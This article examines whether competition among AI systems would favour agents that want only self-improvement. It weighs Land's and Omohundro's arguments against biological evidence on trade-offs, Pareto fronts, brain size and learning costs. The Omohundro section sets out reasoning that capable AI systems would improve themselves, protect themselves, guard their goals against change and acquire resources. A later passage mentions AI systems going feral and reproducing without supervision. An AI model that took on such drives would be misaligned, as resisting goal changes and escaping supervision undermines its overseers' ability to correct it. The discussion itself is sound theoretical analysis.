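# Fitness trade-offs and whether competition selects for relentless self-improvers

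## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A relentless self-improver is a hypothetical AI system whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to raise its own capability. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that competition between AI systems must end with relentless self-improvers, because no other kind of agent can keep up with them. This claim is partly about what very capable agents would want and partly about which types spread through a population and which die out. Evolutionary biologists have studied the second question for more than a century, in organisms where an advantage in one trait often comes with a loss in another.

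### Land's claim and the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Land stated the claim most sharply, in blog posts of the 2010s. He holds that an intelligence which improves itself will outcompete one that serves any outside goal. He bases this on a view of where goals come from, given in his post "Against Orthogonality" and quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017): "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal. An instrumental value, or instrumental goal, is something an agent wants because it serves another goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. On this view, food, status and exploration helped animals leave offspring, and animals came to want them for their own sake. Intelligence helps with nearly everything, so Land expects it to outgrow the other goals and become the only final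 goal left.

Pollack, who sides against Land, still finds the sentence about nature plausible. It may well be true, but it gives Land's argument little support. If final goals are means that grew into ends, evolution has produced many of them, and they persist together in the same animals. Humans, for example, have kept a sweet tooth and a sex drive alongside an interest in mathematics. The history of goals gives no reason to expect a single winner, so Land's argument also requires competition to remove the others.

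*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, argues that among agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, some goals have "a systematic Darwinian advantage" over others. The favoured goals directly involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and modelling the world better. The essay predicts that if competition has an end point, it is the optimization of intelligence, rather than human morality or an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. It does not claim that the winners would treat people well. Two supporting arguments are that intelligence is useful in every environment, whereas a claw is useful in only one, and that an agent uses computing power to keep a fixed goal intact while its picture of the world changes.

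Both writers argue against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make more paperclips.

The essay accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among all possible minds. It rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary goals remain the plausible result after real training, self-modification and competition. Many defenders of orthogonality would not recognise the empirical version as theirs, because they mean the thesis as a statement about which minds someone could build. A person may therefore fully accept their thesis and still expect every paperclip maximizer to lose to its rivals. Whether it would lose is a question about competition, which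 arguments about the space of possible minds can't settle.

### Omohundro's argument from reasoning

Land built on an earlier argument that works quite differently. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources.

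In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from 2008, Omohundro (2009) explains the argument with a robot that cares only about playing chess. Once it is capable enough, the robot can change its own software and hardware. A change that makes its algorithms more efficient or speeds up its learning will improve every game it plays from then on, so few other actions help its chess as much. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

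The same foresight makes the robot cautious. A modification that subtly altered its goal would lead it to spend its whole future on something other than chess, which it would now consider a disaster. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, to make their goals explicit and to guard them. He lists a few exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman that involves competition. An agent may gain by adding to its goals a desire to punish anyone who harms it and showing this to its rivals, because doing so makes its threat credible. In that case competition does change what the agent wants, but the new desire is for revenge rather than self-improvement.

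The drives also fail for some goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself and let the stronger pursue the goal alone. These cases are rare and don't refute the general argument.

This reasoning applies even without competition. A chess robot alone on a planet, with no copies or rivals, would have the same motive to improve itself. Selection, by contrast, requires a population but no foresight from its members, which is why bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics without any understanding of the benefit.

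Omohundro drew much the same contrast himself. Take an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and waste its resources, and another agent can make money from it. Markets and evolution both tend to remove such flaws, but only the ones that some competitor currently exploits. A system that examines its own structure can look for every possible flaw and repair it in advance, if the repair is not too expensive. (That last condition, which Omohundro mentions only in passing, is where much of the biology comes in.)

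The two arguments reach different conclusions. Omohundro's robot improves itself but remains a chess robot, because it protects the goal that gave it a reason to improve, while the winner Land describes no longer has chess as a goal. If Omohundro is right about nearly all capable agents, nearly all of them improve themselves, and selection cannot favour a trait that every competitor already has. His argument supports the view that capable agents will work hard on their own design, but it does not support, and may even weaken, the view that agents who want self-improvement for its own sake will beat agents who improve themselves for the sake of chess.

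### Three versions of the claim

Writers on the subject often slide between claims of very different strength, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The weak claim is that agents that never improve lose to agents that do. For example, a translation service might spend two per cent of its revenue each year on a better model and the rest on serving customers. It fits the weak claim if it takes customers from a rival that has run the same model since it opened. This is by far the easiest of the three versions to defend, but it can still fail where conditions don't change and an improvement takes more resources than it brings in.

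The moderate claim is that the winners of competition, whatever they want, spend most of their resources on improving themselves. A paperclip maximizer fits this description if it puts nine tenths of its computing power into research on its own design and intends to make paperclips once that research stops producing useful improvements. The chess robot would also fit if it were willing to put off chess while it improved itself.

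The strong claim is that competition ends with relentless self-improvers displacing every other kind of agent. A relentless self-improver has no further goal, such as making paperclips, that its improvements serve. It may sell translations or design chips, but only to pay for its next improvement, and it has nothing else to do once there are no improvements left to buy.

The moderate claim is about what winners spend their resources on, and the strong claim is about what they want. Neither claim implies the other. An agent that wanted only capability might still have to spend most of its income on energy, customers and defence, while an agent that wanted paperclips might spend nearly everything on research for a thousand years. Heavy spending on self-improvement is therefore poor evidence about final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* moves between the two claims without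 saying so. Its main thesis is about which goals have the advantage, but near the end it predicts that winners will "route more and more of their behavior through intelligence enhancement", because whatever else they want depends on it. That prediction would hold even if the winners were patient paperclip maximizers.

### Selection, fitness and trade-offs

Selection requires three things. Members of a population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (inheritance), and some types must leave more copies than others because of those differences (differential copying). If any of these is missing, no trait spreads by selection, however intense the competition. Inheritance is especially important for self-improvers because they change themselves. If a self-improver's later versions do not keep the desire to improve, selection cannot make that desire more common.

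Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants, relative to its rivals. It differs from intelligence or strength. One reader of the April 2026 essay pointed to ants, which are enormously successful because they are so well adapted to their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of small programs that copy and mutate quickly might beat very smart agents in a similar way. The author answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The reader and the author are measuring different things, since ants far outnumber people but people have far more control over what happens to ants than ants have over what happens to people.

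Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for one type to displace another, provided that it lasts. If type A multiplies by a factor *a* in each generation and type B by a factor *b*, the ratio of A to B after *t* generations is (*a*/*b*)^*t* times its starting value. With a steady advantage of one per cent, a type that begins as one individual in a thousand will make up 999 in a thousand after about 1,390 generations. With an advantage of ten per cent, this takes about 145.

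A self-improver seems to have an even better case, because its edge can grow. Suppose an ordinary rival multiplies by a constant 1.10 per generation. The self-improver starts from a factor of 1.00, since it diverts effort into research, but the research raises that factor by half a per cent every generation. For nineteen generations the self-improver loses ground, and the ratio of its numbers to the rival's falls to about 42 per cent of its starting value. From the twentieth generation it grows faster than the rival. By the thirty-eighth the ratio is back above its starting value, and by the hundredth it is about six million times that value. This is the intuition behind Land's claim, and with these numbers it is correct. But if the improvements run out at the fifteenth generation, the self-improver never catches up.

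The example contains a trade-off, meaning that at a given budget, a gain in one trait requires a loss in another. Chips training a successor cannot serve customers at the same time. The budget must be held fixed because a company with twice as many chips as its rival can do more research and also serve more customers. Research and sales may therefore rise together across companies, even though each company still has to divide its chips between them.

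Selection also stops when no rivals remain. The April essay treats as its strongest objection the possibility that a system with a crude goal might win once, early, and then prevent any further competition. It replies that permanent control is itself a hard problem, because the victor would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which reward intelligence. That is a fair point, but it is Omohundro's, and it explains why the victor would stay intelligent while pursuing a goal such as making paperclips. There would still be no competitors to penalize that goal, unless the victor's descendants began to compete with one another.

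### What counts as copying for an AI system

In most animals it is clear enough what counts as a copy, because parents have offspring. AI systems offer at least four candidates.

The most literal candidate for what gets copied is the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it exactly at almost no cost. Inheritance is perfect, but exact duplicates supply no variation until someone retrains or alters them. Successor models look more like offspring. A developer builds a new model with the code, data and methods that worked for the last one, and sometimes with the last one's outputs. The successor inherits something like a recipe, and the developer can drop any part of it, including whatever made the earlier model inclined to improve itself.

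Market share is a third possibility. A model gains it when more people use it, and the operator then runs more instances. The last candidate is compute, the share of the world's chips that run a given type of system. It resembles the biomass that ecologists measure. Growth counts as a kind of copying, so an agent that doubles its hardware counts for twice as much, even if it never produces a separate descendant.

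Different models can lead on each of these counts at once. A small free model might have the most copies of its weights, an expensive one the most paying customers, and a third, which its owner has never released, might run on the most chips. So the claim that self-improvers will win is indefinite until someone specifies what they will have the most of. Compute is probably the count that best suits Land's argument, since an agent that wants capability will want chips whether or not it wants descendants.

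It also matters whether people control the selection. In breeder selection, people decide what to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In ecosystem selection, copying happens without their control. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, emphasises breeder selection. It argues that where people with foresight select AI systems for traits they want, such as docility and obedience, it is unclear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems. The paper agrees with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and reproduced without supervision. Under breeder selection, a desire for self-improvement spreads only as far as developers and customers want it or fail to notice it. The claim that competition will reward this desire whatever people prefer therefore assumes ecosystem selection,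 or at least breeders who have lost much of their freedom to choose.

### What the strong claim needs

The strong claim holds only if relentless self-improvers keep a higher net growth factor than every other kind of agent for long enough to drive the others out. That seems to require five premises.

1. Improvement is cheap enough. Whatever a self-improver spends on research it cannot spend on copying, earning or defending itself, and it has to survive the period before the research pays.
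2. The returns last. Under diminishing returns, each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the one before. A rival that improves itself as long as this pays, and then stops, could pull ahead of an agent that never stops.
3. One design wins everywhere. A niche is the set of resources and conditions on which a type can hold its own against rivals. If different niches reward different designs, several types can survive indefinitely. The same can happen under frequency dependence, where a strategy's fitness changes with how common it is.
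4. Improvements stay with their maker. If rivals can copy a better method for less than it cost to find, the self-improver pays for gains that everyone shares.
5. Wanting improvement beats merely using it. An agent with some other final goal can improve itself as hard as competition demands. The strong claim requires that it still does worse than an agent that wants improvement for its own sake.

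The weaker versions require much less. The weak claim holds, roughly, if some modest improvements yield more resources than they use. The moderate claim requires returns to stay high for a long time and improvements to remain at least partly private, since an agent has little reason to put heavy resources into research if its rivals soon get the results without doing the work. Neither version depends on what the winners want.

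The premises can also be partly true. A method that leaks to rivals after ten years protects its maker far better than one that leaks in a week, and a self-improver might lose a few niches and still hold most of the world's compute. So even if a premise fails, relentless self-improvers can still be common, or even dominant, without being the only competitors left.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says its argument would be weakened if agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. Such losses would count against both the moderate claim and the strong claim. Wins by the intelligence optimizers would be harder to interpret, because an agent that improves itself in order to play chess may win the same contests, by the same means, as one that cares only about improving.

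## Why no design is best at everything

### The Darwinian demon

The strong claim would be easy to defend if a single design could be best at everything, because selection would then favour the same kind of agent in every environment. Biologists call an imaginary organism with such a design a Darwinian demon, a term from a 1979 paper by the ecologist Richard Law. It maximises every component of fitness at once, so it breeds as soon as it is born, has unlimited offspring and never dies. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* points out that the absence of such organisms needs explaining, because selection favours both longer life and more offspring.

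The usual explanation is that an animal has limited energy to divide among the components of fitness. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs* compares this to a zero-sum game. For example, *The stagnation paradox* notes that parents that raise too large a brood have difficulty surviving to breed again. Parents that raise a moderate brood can therefore leave more descendants than parents that raise the largest possible one.

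Some trade-offs remain even when energy is plentiful. A beak can't be both thick enough to crack large seeds and thin enough to probe flowers. AI systems probably face similar trade-offs, since no number of chips lets one system answer a question instantly and also think about it for an hour.

Trade-offs also arise in software that evolves. Avida is a platform in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. According to *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, earlier work found that programs in Avida specialised mainly because mutations that helped them use one resource hurt their use of another. Experimenters cannot adjust the severity of these trade-offs in Avida, so the paper adds a simulation in which they can. In that simulation, harsher trade-offs produced narrower specialists. Without trade-offs, according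 to the paper, a generalist "superspecies" should evolve and a few species should dominate. That is close to what the strong claim predicts for AI, so whether the prediction holds depends a good deal on how severe the trade-offs are between the tasks AI systems perform.

### Specialists and the compromises between them

Trade-offs rule out the demon, but they leave open which of the possible designs survive. A group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel proposed a general answer in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval and colleagues, 2012).

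The model starts with measurable traits, such as the length and depth of a beak. If each trait is one axis of a graph, every possible organism is a point on it. The organism must perform several tasks, and a performance function for each task gives how well a body with those traits performs it. Fitness increases with performance at each task. The model doesn't require knowing how much each task contributes to fitness, which biologists rarely know.

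If a design is worse at every task than another possible design, selection will eliminate it, however much each task contributes to fitness. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, those that cannot be improved at one task without getting worse at another. The habitat determines which design on the front is fittest. Where seeds are hard, for instance, crushing power counts for more.

To find the shape of the front, Shoval and colleagues add two assumptions. Each task has a single best design, which they call its archetype, and performance at the task falls as a design gets further from that archetype. With two tasks, any design off the line segment between the archetypes is further from both of them than the nearest point on the segment is. The design at that point is therefore better at both tasks, so only designs on the segment survive.

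With three tasks the same reasoning leaves a triangle, including its interior, and with four a tetrahedron. In general, every surviving design is a weighted average of the archetypes,

*v* = *q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the archetypes for the *k* tasks, and the weights *q* are never negative and add up to one. A task gets a larger weight the more fitness depends on it. The number of traits makes no difference, so if three tasks matter, even a hundred measurements per animal should fall on a flat triangle. If performance at different tasks falls off in different ways, the edges bend a little but the corners remain.

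The Pareto front includes specialists as well as generalists. An organism that is superb at one task and hopeless at the others is on the front because no other organism beats it at its own task. An AI system that does nothing but research on itself could therefore also be on the front, as long as no other design does that research better.

Darwin's ground finches are the best-known example in the paper. Shoval and colleagues analysed five beak and body measurements from a study by the biologist Peter Grant and colleagues. Two combined measures, roughly body size and beak shape, captured 99 per cent of the variation. Plotted on those two axes, the birds filled a triangle. Fewer than one in 10,000 randomised versions of the data filled a triangle as well as the real data did. The cactus finch, which probes for insects and nectar with its long beak, was near one corner. The large ground finch,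 which crushes large, hard seeds, was near another, and the small ground finch, which eats small, soft seeds, was near the third. Species in between had mixed diets.

### Whether the triangles are real

A triangle in the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because other processes can also produce one. The ecologist Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that the finch data covered only six species. Birds of the same species resemble one another because they are related, so the data contained at most six independent points, too few to establish any shape.

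In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang (2021) tested ParTI, the program the Weizmann group wrote to find Pareto fronts. They simulated 100 species on a random family tree and let 100 traits drift without selection, so there was no optimisation to find. ParTI reported a significant front in 75 of 100 runs, where a sound test would have done so in about five. It reported none when they made all the species equally related, so shared ancestry was enough to produce the false fronts.

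Sun and Zhang found a second problem in the choices that researchers make before the analysis, such as which weakly varying genes to leave out. On random data from unrelated individuals, ParTI gave false positives 4 per cent of the time if the researcher made no such choices, and 81 per cent of the time if the researcher tried ten cutoffs and kept any significant result. Sun and Zhang concluded that scientists should treat almost all fronts found with ParTI as false until better methods confirm them.

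The Weizmann group and its collaborators called these criticisms baseless. In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (2021), Adler, Tendler and colleagues introduced a stricter test, which shuffles traits only between the closest relatives. This preserves family resemblance, so a triangle that comes from ancestry alone should still appear in the shuffled data. Two published triangles, one for the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid) and one for body mass and longevity in mammals, fitted the real data significantly better than the shuffled data. A different test, by Mikami and Iwasaki, had found neither significant, but Adler and colleagues reply that it generates absurdly extreme trait values. On the second problem, they say that their group published only results that held up under different reasonable choices.

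Their best evidence is probably the history of the ammonites. One mass extinction left only five genera and another left only two, yet each time the descendants spread out to fill statistically the same triangle. Ancestry alone seems unlikely to explain that. Sun and Zhang accept this reasoning but point out that few datasets span a mass extinction. The finch result remains in doubt because the reanalysis covered ammonites and mammals, not finches, and Mikami and Iwasaki's test found no significant front in the finch data either.

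Both sides accept that trade-offs exist, and Sun and Zhang call Pareto optimality "a valuable idea". They disagree about whether the shape of a data cloud can prove that selection has optimised anything. Shoval and colleagues had already proposed more direct tests in 2012. Their theory fails in a given case if someone finds a mutant that beats existing organisms at every task, or a compromise design that beats a specialist at the specialist's own task. Both tests require measuring performance, which is laborious in finches but much easier in AI systems, because anyone with access can run two models on the same tasks.

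### Dividing a budget between users and research

Suppose an agent gives a share *e* of its budget to serving users and the remaining 1 − *e* to research on itself, and its performance at each task equals that task's share. Every possible division then lies on the Pareto front, because doing better at one task always means doing worse at the other. The winning division depends on how the two performances combine into fitness.

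One possibility is that they multiply:

fitness = *e*^*w* × (1 − *e*)^(1 − *w*),

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of serving users. To find the best division, take the logarithm, *w* ln *e* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *e*), and set its slope to zero. This gives *w*/*e* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *e*), so the best *e* equals *w*. If *w* is 0.7, the agent should spend 70 per cent of its budget on users, for a fitness of 0.54. A pure researcher scores zero, but so does an agent that does no research at all.

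The performances could instead add up, so that fitness = *we* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*). With *w* at 0.7, this simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4*e*, which is highest when the agent spends everything on users.

| Share spent on users | Fitness if performances multiply | Fitness if performances add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure researcher) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
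| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 1 (no research) | 0 | 0.70 |

In the additive case, a design that does only one task always wins unless *w* is exactly one half, when all divisions between the tasks do equally well. Here the winner does no research, but if *w* were 0.3, the winner would do only research. Addition is the right model if success at one task can make up for complete failure at the other, as when a laboratory with generous investors might survive for years without customers. Multiplication fits better where an agent needs both customers to pay for its electricity and research to keep its product from becoming obsolete.

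The multiplicative case does not always favour a balanced budget either. If *w* were 0.1, the best agent would spend nine tenths of its budget on research, as the moderate claim predicts. The example also assumes the split stays fixed over time, although an agent might do better to research first and serve users later.

Small errors also compound over generations. With *w* at 0.7, an agent that splits its budget evenly is only 8 per cent less fit than the best agent. If fitness is the factor by which each type's population multiplies per generation, the even splitter's population still shrinks about 3,700-fold relative to the best agent's in a hundred generations.

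The example rules out a way of spending in only one of the two cases. It doesn't rule out a final goal, because a relentless self-improver could spend 70 per cent on users too.

### When extremists win

The ecologist Richard Levins worked on the general version of this problem in the 1960s. *The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts that he asked why every species is not a flexible generalist, given that environments vary everywhere and a generalist can use more of what they offer. Adapting to different conditions had to have some disadvantage. Levins found that the outcome depended on the shape of the trade-off and on how the environment varied in space and time.

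His tool was the fitness set, the region that all possible designs fill on a graph of fitness in environment A against fitness in environment B. The A specialist is at one extreme and the B specialist at the other, and the outer edge between them is the Pareto front. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* applies the fitness set to the question of when a population of bacteria should be uniform. If the front bulges outward, a generalist is nearly as good as each specialist in that specialist's environment, and the best population consists of generalists. If it bows inward, the generalist is poor in both environments, and a mixture of the two specialists does better than any single design.

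The budget example can produce both shapes. Suppose performance is the square root of the share spent, so that the first units of effort achieve the most. An agent that splits its budget evenly between two tasks reaches 0.71 at each, while a specialist reaches 1 at one and 0 at the other. If fitness is the average of the two performances, the even splitter's fitness is 0.71 and each specialist's is 0.5. Now suppose performance is the square of the share, so that small efforts achieve almost nothing. The even splitter reaches only 0.25 at each task, so its fitness is 0.25, while each specialist's is still 0.5.

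The front for AI research could plausibly have either shape. If the easiest improvements come first, a modest research budget captures much of the benefit and the front bulges outward. But if a training run has to reach a certain size before it yields a usable model, half the budget may produce nothing usable, and the front bows inward.

Extremists do not always win, even when the trade-off curve bows inward. If fitness multiplies, squaring both performances squares every agent's fitness, so the best share for users is still 70 per cent, with a fitness of 0.29. The pure researcher still scores zero.

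One reason fitness might multiply is that conditions change over time. When a population lives through different conditions in turn, its growth factors multiply from year to year, so a single year with a factor of zero wipes it out, however good the other years were. If seven years in ten reward service to users and three reward research, the long-run growth factor per year is *e*^0.7 × (1 − *e*)^0.3, the same formula as before. A population spread over both environments at once adds up its offspring from each, so it can survive failure in one. Extremists would therefore tend to do worse in an economy that swings between boom and shortage than in one where both conditions always exist somewhere.

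The change from generalists to specialists can be abrupt. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* models bacteria that trade growth rate against lag, the delay before they start to grow. Whether one generalist or a mixture is best depends on the curvature of that trade-off. As soon as a mixture is best, it consists of the most extreme types available rather than mild specialists.

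*Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony under different fecundity and viability* gives a short proof of a similar result for cells in a colony. Suppose two cells each divide their effort between reproduction and keeping the colony alive. Shifting a little reproduction from one cell to the other, in either direction, leaves the colony's total reproduction unchanged. But if the trade-off bows inward, at least one of the two shifts must raise the colony's chance of survival. Any arrangement with two generalists can therefore be improved, so in the best colony every cell is a specialist, with at most one exception.

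An AI developer that runs thousands of copies of a model is in some ways like such a colony. It could assign some copies only to research and pay for them with what the other copies earn. Extreme researchers might then be common and very successful, but they would be part of an organisation that also serves users. Whether specialists can survive without a common owner depends on frequency dependence, which the fitness set leaves out.

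A trade-off alone therefore does not rule out extremists. Critics of Land's argument also have to show that neglecting other tasks is fatal, or at least that a compromise loses little at each task.

### How unequal budgets hide a trade-off

Animals that invest more in one trait often don't have less of another, which is surprising if trade-offs are so common. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which comparisons of individuals often showed little or no sign of the expected trade-offs. A second meta-analysis, of genetic correlations, found that survival tended to be positively correlated with other components of fitness.

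Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong gave the standard explanation in 1986. Individuals differ both in how they divide their resources and in how much they have to divide, just as some companies have more chips than others. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* summarises the rule that a trade-off shows up between individuals only when they differ more in allocation than in acquisition.

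The algebra is simple enough to apply to AI developers. Give each developer a number of chips and let it spend some share of them on research and the rest on users. Call the average research share *m* and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) *s*. Let *c* be the standard deviation of the number of chips divided by its average. If the research share is unrelated to the number of chips, chips spent on research and chips spent on users rise together across developers whenever

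*m*(1 − *m*)*c*² > *s*²(1 + *c*²).

Suppose the average developer uses half its chips for research. If developers differ little in size (*c* = 0.1), the trade-off becomes visible in a comparison between companies once their research shares typically differ from the average by more than 5 percentage points. If they differ greatly in size (*c* = 1), the threshold is 35 points, so some developers would have to use nearly all their chips for research and others almost none.

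For example, a developer with 100,000 chips that uses 60 per cent of them for research has 60,000 for research and 40,000 for users. A rival with 10,000 chips that uses 30 per cent for research has 3,000 for research and 7,000 for users. The larger developer does far more research and serves far more people because it has ten times as many chips. The comparison doesn't show that it can do this research without losing customers, or that the rival would catch up by copying its priorities. Better evidence would come from developers with similar amounts of compute, or from a single developer before and after it moved chips from one use to the other.

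Comparing developers at equal budgets can also overcorrect. A developer may have more chips because its earlier research produced a better model, which brought in customers and investors. The comparison then leaves out the main way self-improvement helps a developer. A fair comparison would account for how much each developer's past research added to its present budget, which can't be determined from a snapshot of the industry.

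A large budget can also make up for a bad division. In the multiplicative example, an agent that spends 90 per cent on research has a fitness of 0.19 per unit of budget, against 0.54 for the best division. It would need 2.8 times the budget to match an agent that uses the best division. An extreme self-improver that starts with far more resources could therefore beat rivals that divide theirs better, for as long as its lead in resources stays large enough.

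A weakness of the unequal-budgets explanation is that researchers can use it to explain away any failure to find a trade-off. When survival and reproduction rise together, the trade-off may be hidden, weak, or absent. Only an experiment that changes one trait while keeping the budget fixed can distinguish these possibilities.

### Fast-growing competitors with several tasks

Cancer is perhaps the closest thing in biology to an uncontrolled race to grow. Tumour cells can divide within days, they compete for space and food, and a mutation that helps them multiply spreads quickly. If competition this intense always rewarded a single ability, tumours would be a good place to see it.

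Hausser, Szekely and colleagues (2019), in *Tumor diversity and the trade-off between universal cancer tasks*, used ParTI to analyse gene activity in tumours from 15 types of cancer. In six types, including breast, colon and liver cancer, the data filled a clear shape with three to five corners. Two more types were borderline, and the other seven had no clear shape. The researchers suggest that those seven may have one dominant task, too many tasks to distinguish, or messy data.

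They then pooled the 3,180 tumours from the six types with clear shapes, after removing the average differences between tissues. The pooled tumours lay within a five-cornered shape, and the genes active in tumours near each corner suggested a task: cell division, production of biomass and energy, fat synthesis, interaction with the immune system, and invasion of surrounding tissue. Some tumours lay close to a corner, and many lay between corners. Stage II tumours tended to be nearer the corners for division, energy and fat, while the later Stage III tumours tended to be nearer those for immune interaction and invasion. Rapid growth may matter most in the earlier stage and survival in the later one.

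Hausser and colleagues had guessed the tasks from gene activity, so they looked for independent evidence in the effects of drugs. A drug that disrupts a task should do the most harm to tumours that specialise in that task. Among laboratory-grown breast cancer cells, those nearest the cell-division corner were the most sensitive to ixabepilone, which interferes with division. Those nearest the biomass corner were the most sensitive to drugs that block a controller of cell growth. Mutations that drive cancer also tended to push gene activity towards particular corners, whereas harmless mutations pushed it in no particular direction.

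Sun and Zhang's objections apply here too, since the shapes come from ParTI. They note that two studies prepared the same breast cancer data differently, one with normal tissue samples and one without. Adler and colleagues answered part of the criticism by checking the patients' ancestry, which had no significant association with the cancer tasks. The drug results are harder to dismiss, although the tests used only 14 cell lines. Nobody in the study measured how well tumours performed the five tasks. Hausser and colleagues propose doing this next, because tumours that are better at one task should be worse at others if the trade-offs are real. The method remains in use, and *ParTIpy* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that can handle millions of cells.

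For the argument about AI, the study is a plausible example of fast-growing competitors that do not all specialise purely in growth, because cells that divide quickly still have to feed themselves and evade the immune system. It provides less evidence about which competitors displace others. Tumours in different patients never meet, so their variety might only reflect different conditions in different bodies. The single-cell results are more relevant, because cells in the same tumour do compete. In breast tumours, the researchers found specialists in different tasks and generalists side by side. But a tumour rarely has more than a few decades to evolve, and one type might have displaced the others if the patient had lived longer.

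## What brains, learning and faster mutation cost and return

A self-improver needs resources to run the intelligence it already has, and must spend more resources or take risks to gain more. Experiments on animals and bacteria give a rough idea of both burdens. Biologists have bred fish for larger brains and flies for better learning, and measured what the animals lost. They have also followed populations of bacteria in which some types produce useful mutations faster than others. Animals or bacteria in the same experiment get the same food and conditions, so unequal resources are much less likely to hide a trade-off than they are among wild animals or AI developers.

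### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues at Uppsala University published the best-known experiment on brain size in 2013. They set up three separate breeding stocks of guppies from a river in Trinidad where predators are common. From each stock they bred one line for large brains, relative to body length, and one for small brains. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the two kinds of line. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the difference had reached 15.4 per cent, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9 per cent.

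Large-brained females did better in a task where they had to tell groups of symbols apart by number to find food. But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer young in their first broods. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, so biologists had long suspected that an increase in one would require a decrease in the other. A smaller gut might do less harm if it digested food more efficiently, but Kotrschal (2015) found no difference in digestion or in readiness to feed. Large-brained females did grow more slowly for their first ten weeks.

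Whether the larger brain is a net benefit depends on where the fish live. If nothing else differed, a guppy with 19 per cent fewer young would have to be 23 per cent more likely to survive to breed to make up for the loss. A tank without predators offers no such gain in survival. *The quick are the dead*, which reviews such breeding experiments, reports that large-brained guppies survived better than small-brained ones when predators were present. The larger brain could therefore be an advantage in some streams but not in others.

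The benefit to learning is less certain than the costs. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the number task showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A later experiment tested 96 female guppies from the seventh generation on a task in which the cue for food kept switching, and brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning it. A larger brain probably helps guppies with only some problems.

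### Flies and wasps that learn faster

The evolutionary biologist Tadeusz Kawecki, interviewed by The New York Times (2008), likes to ask why most animals have remained dumb if it is so great to be smart. He and Frederic Mery studied the question in fruit flies. They gave flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours again without quinine, and raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bitter flavour therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the selected flies avoided the flavour that had been bitter much more reliably than their ancestors had.

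*Evolutionary ecology of learning* reports that, in at least one set of populations, the improvement carried over from the jelly task to one that involved a different behaviour, other stimuli and another kind of punishment.

Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from the learning lines competed less well for scarce food than larvae from control lines, whether or not they ever had anything to learn. Biologists call this a constitutive cost, a disadvantage that comes from having an ability rather than from using it.

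Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, also found that flies bred for learning had lifespans 15 per cent shorter on average than control flies, and laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. Their development rate, survival from egg to adult and resistance to drying out did not change.

A standard weakness of breeding experiments is that harmful genes can spread by chance in a small population along with the genes that the breeder wants. Burger and colleagues therefore tested the trade-off in reverse, by measuring learning in flies that had evolved longer lives in a separate experiment. When young, these flies learned almost 40 per cent less well than their controls, although the difference disappeared with age. Chance is unlikely to produce the same link in both directions. Similarly, *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to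 nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies evolved worse learning as they adapted to poor food.

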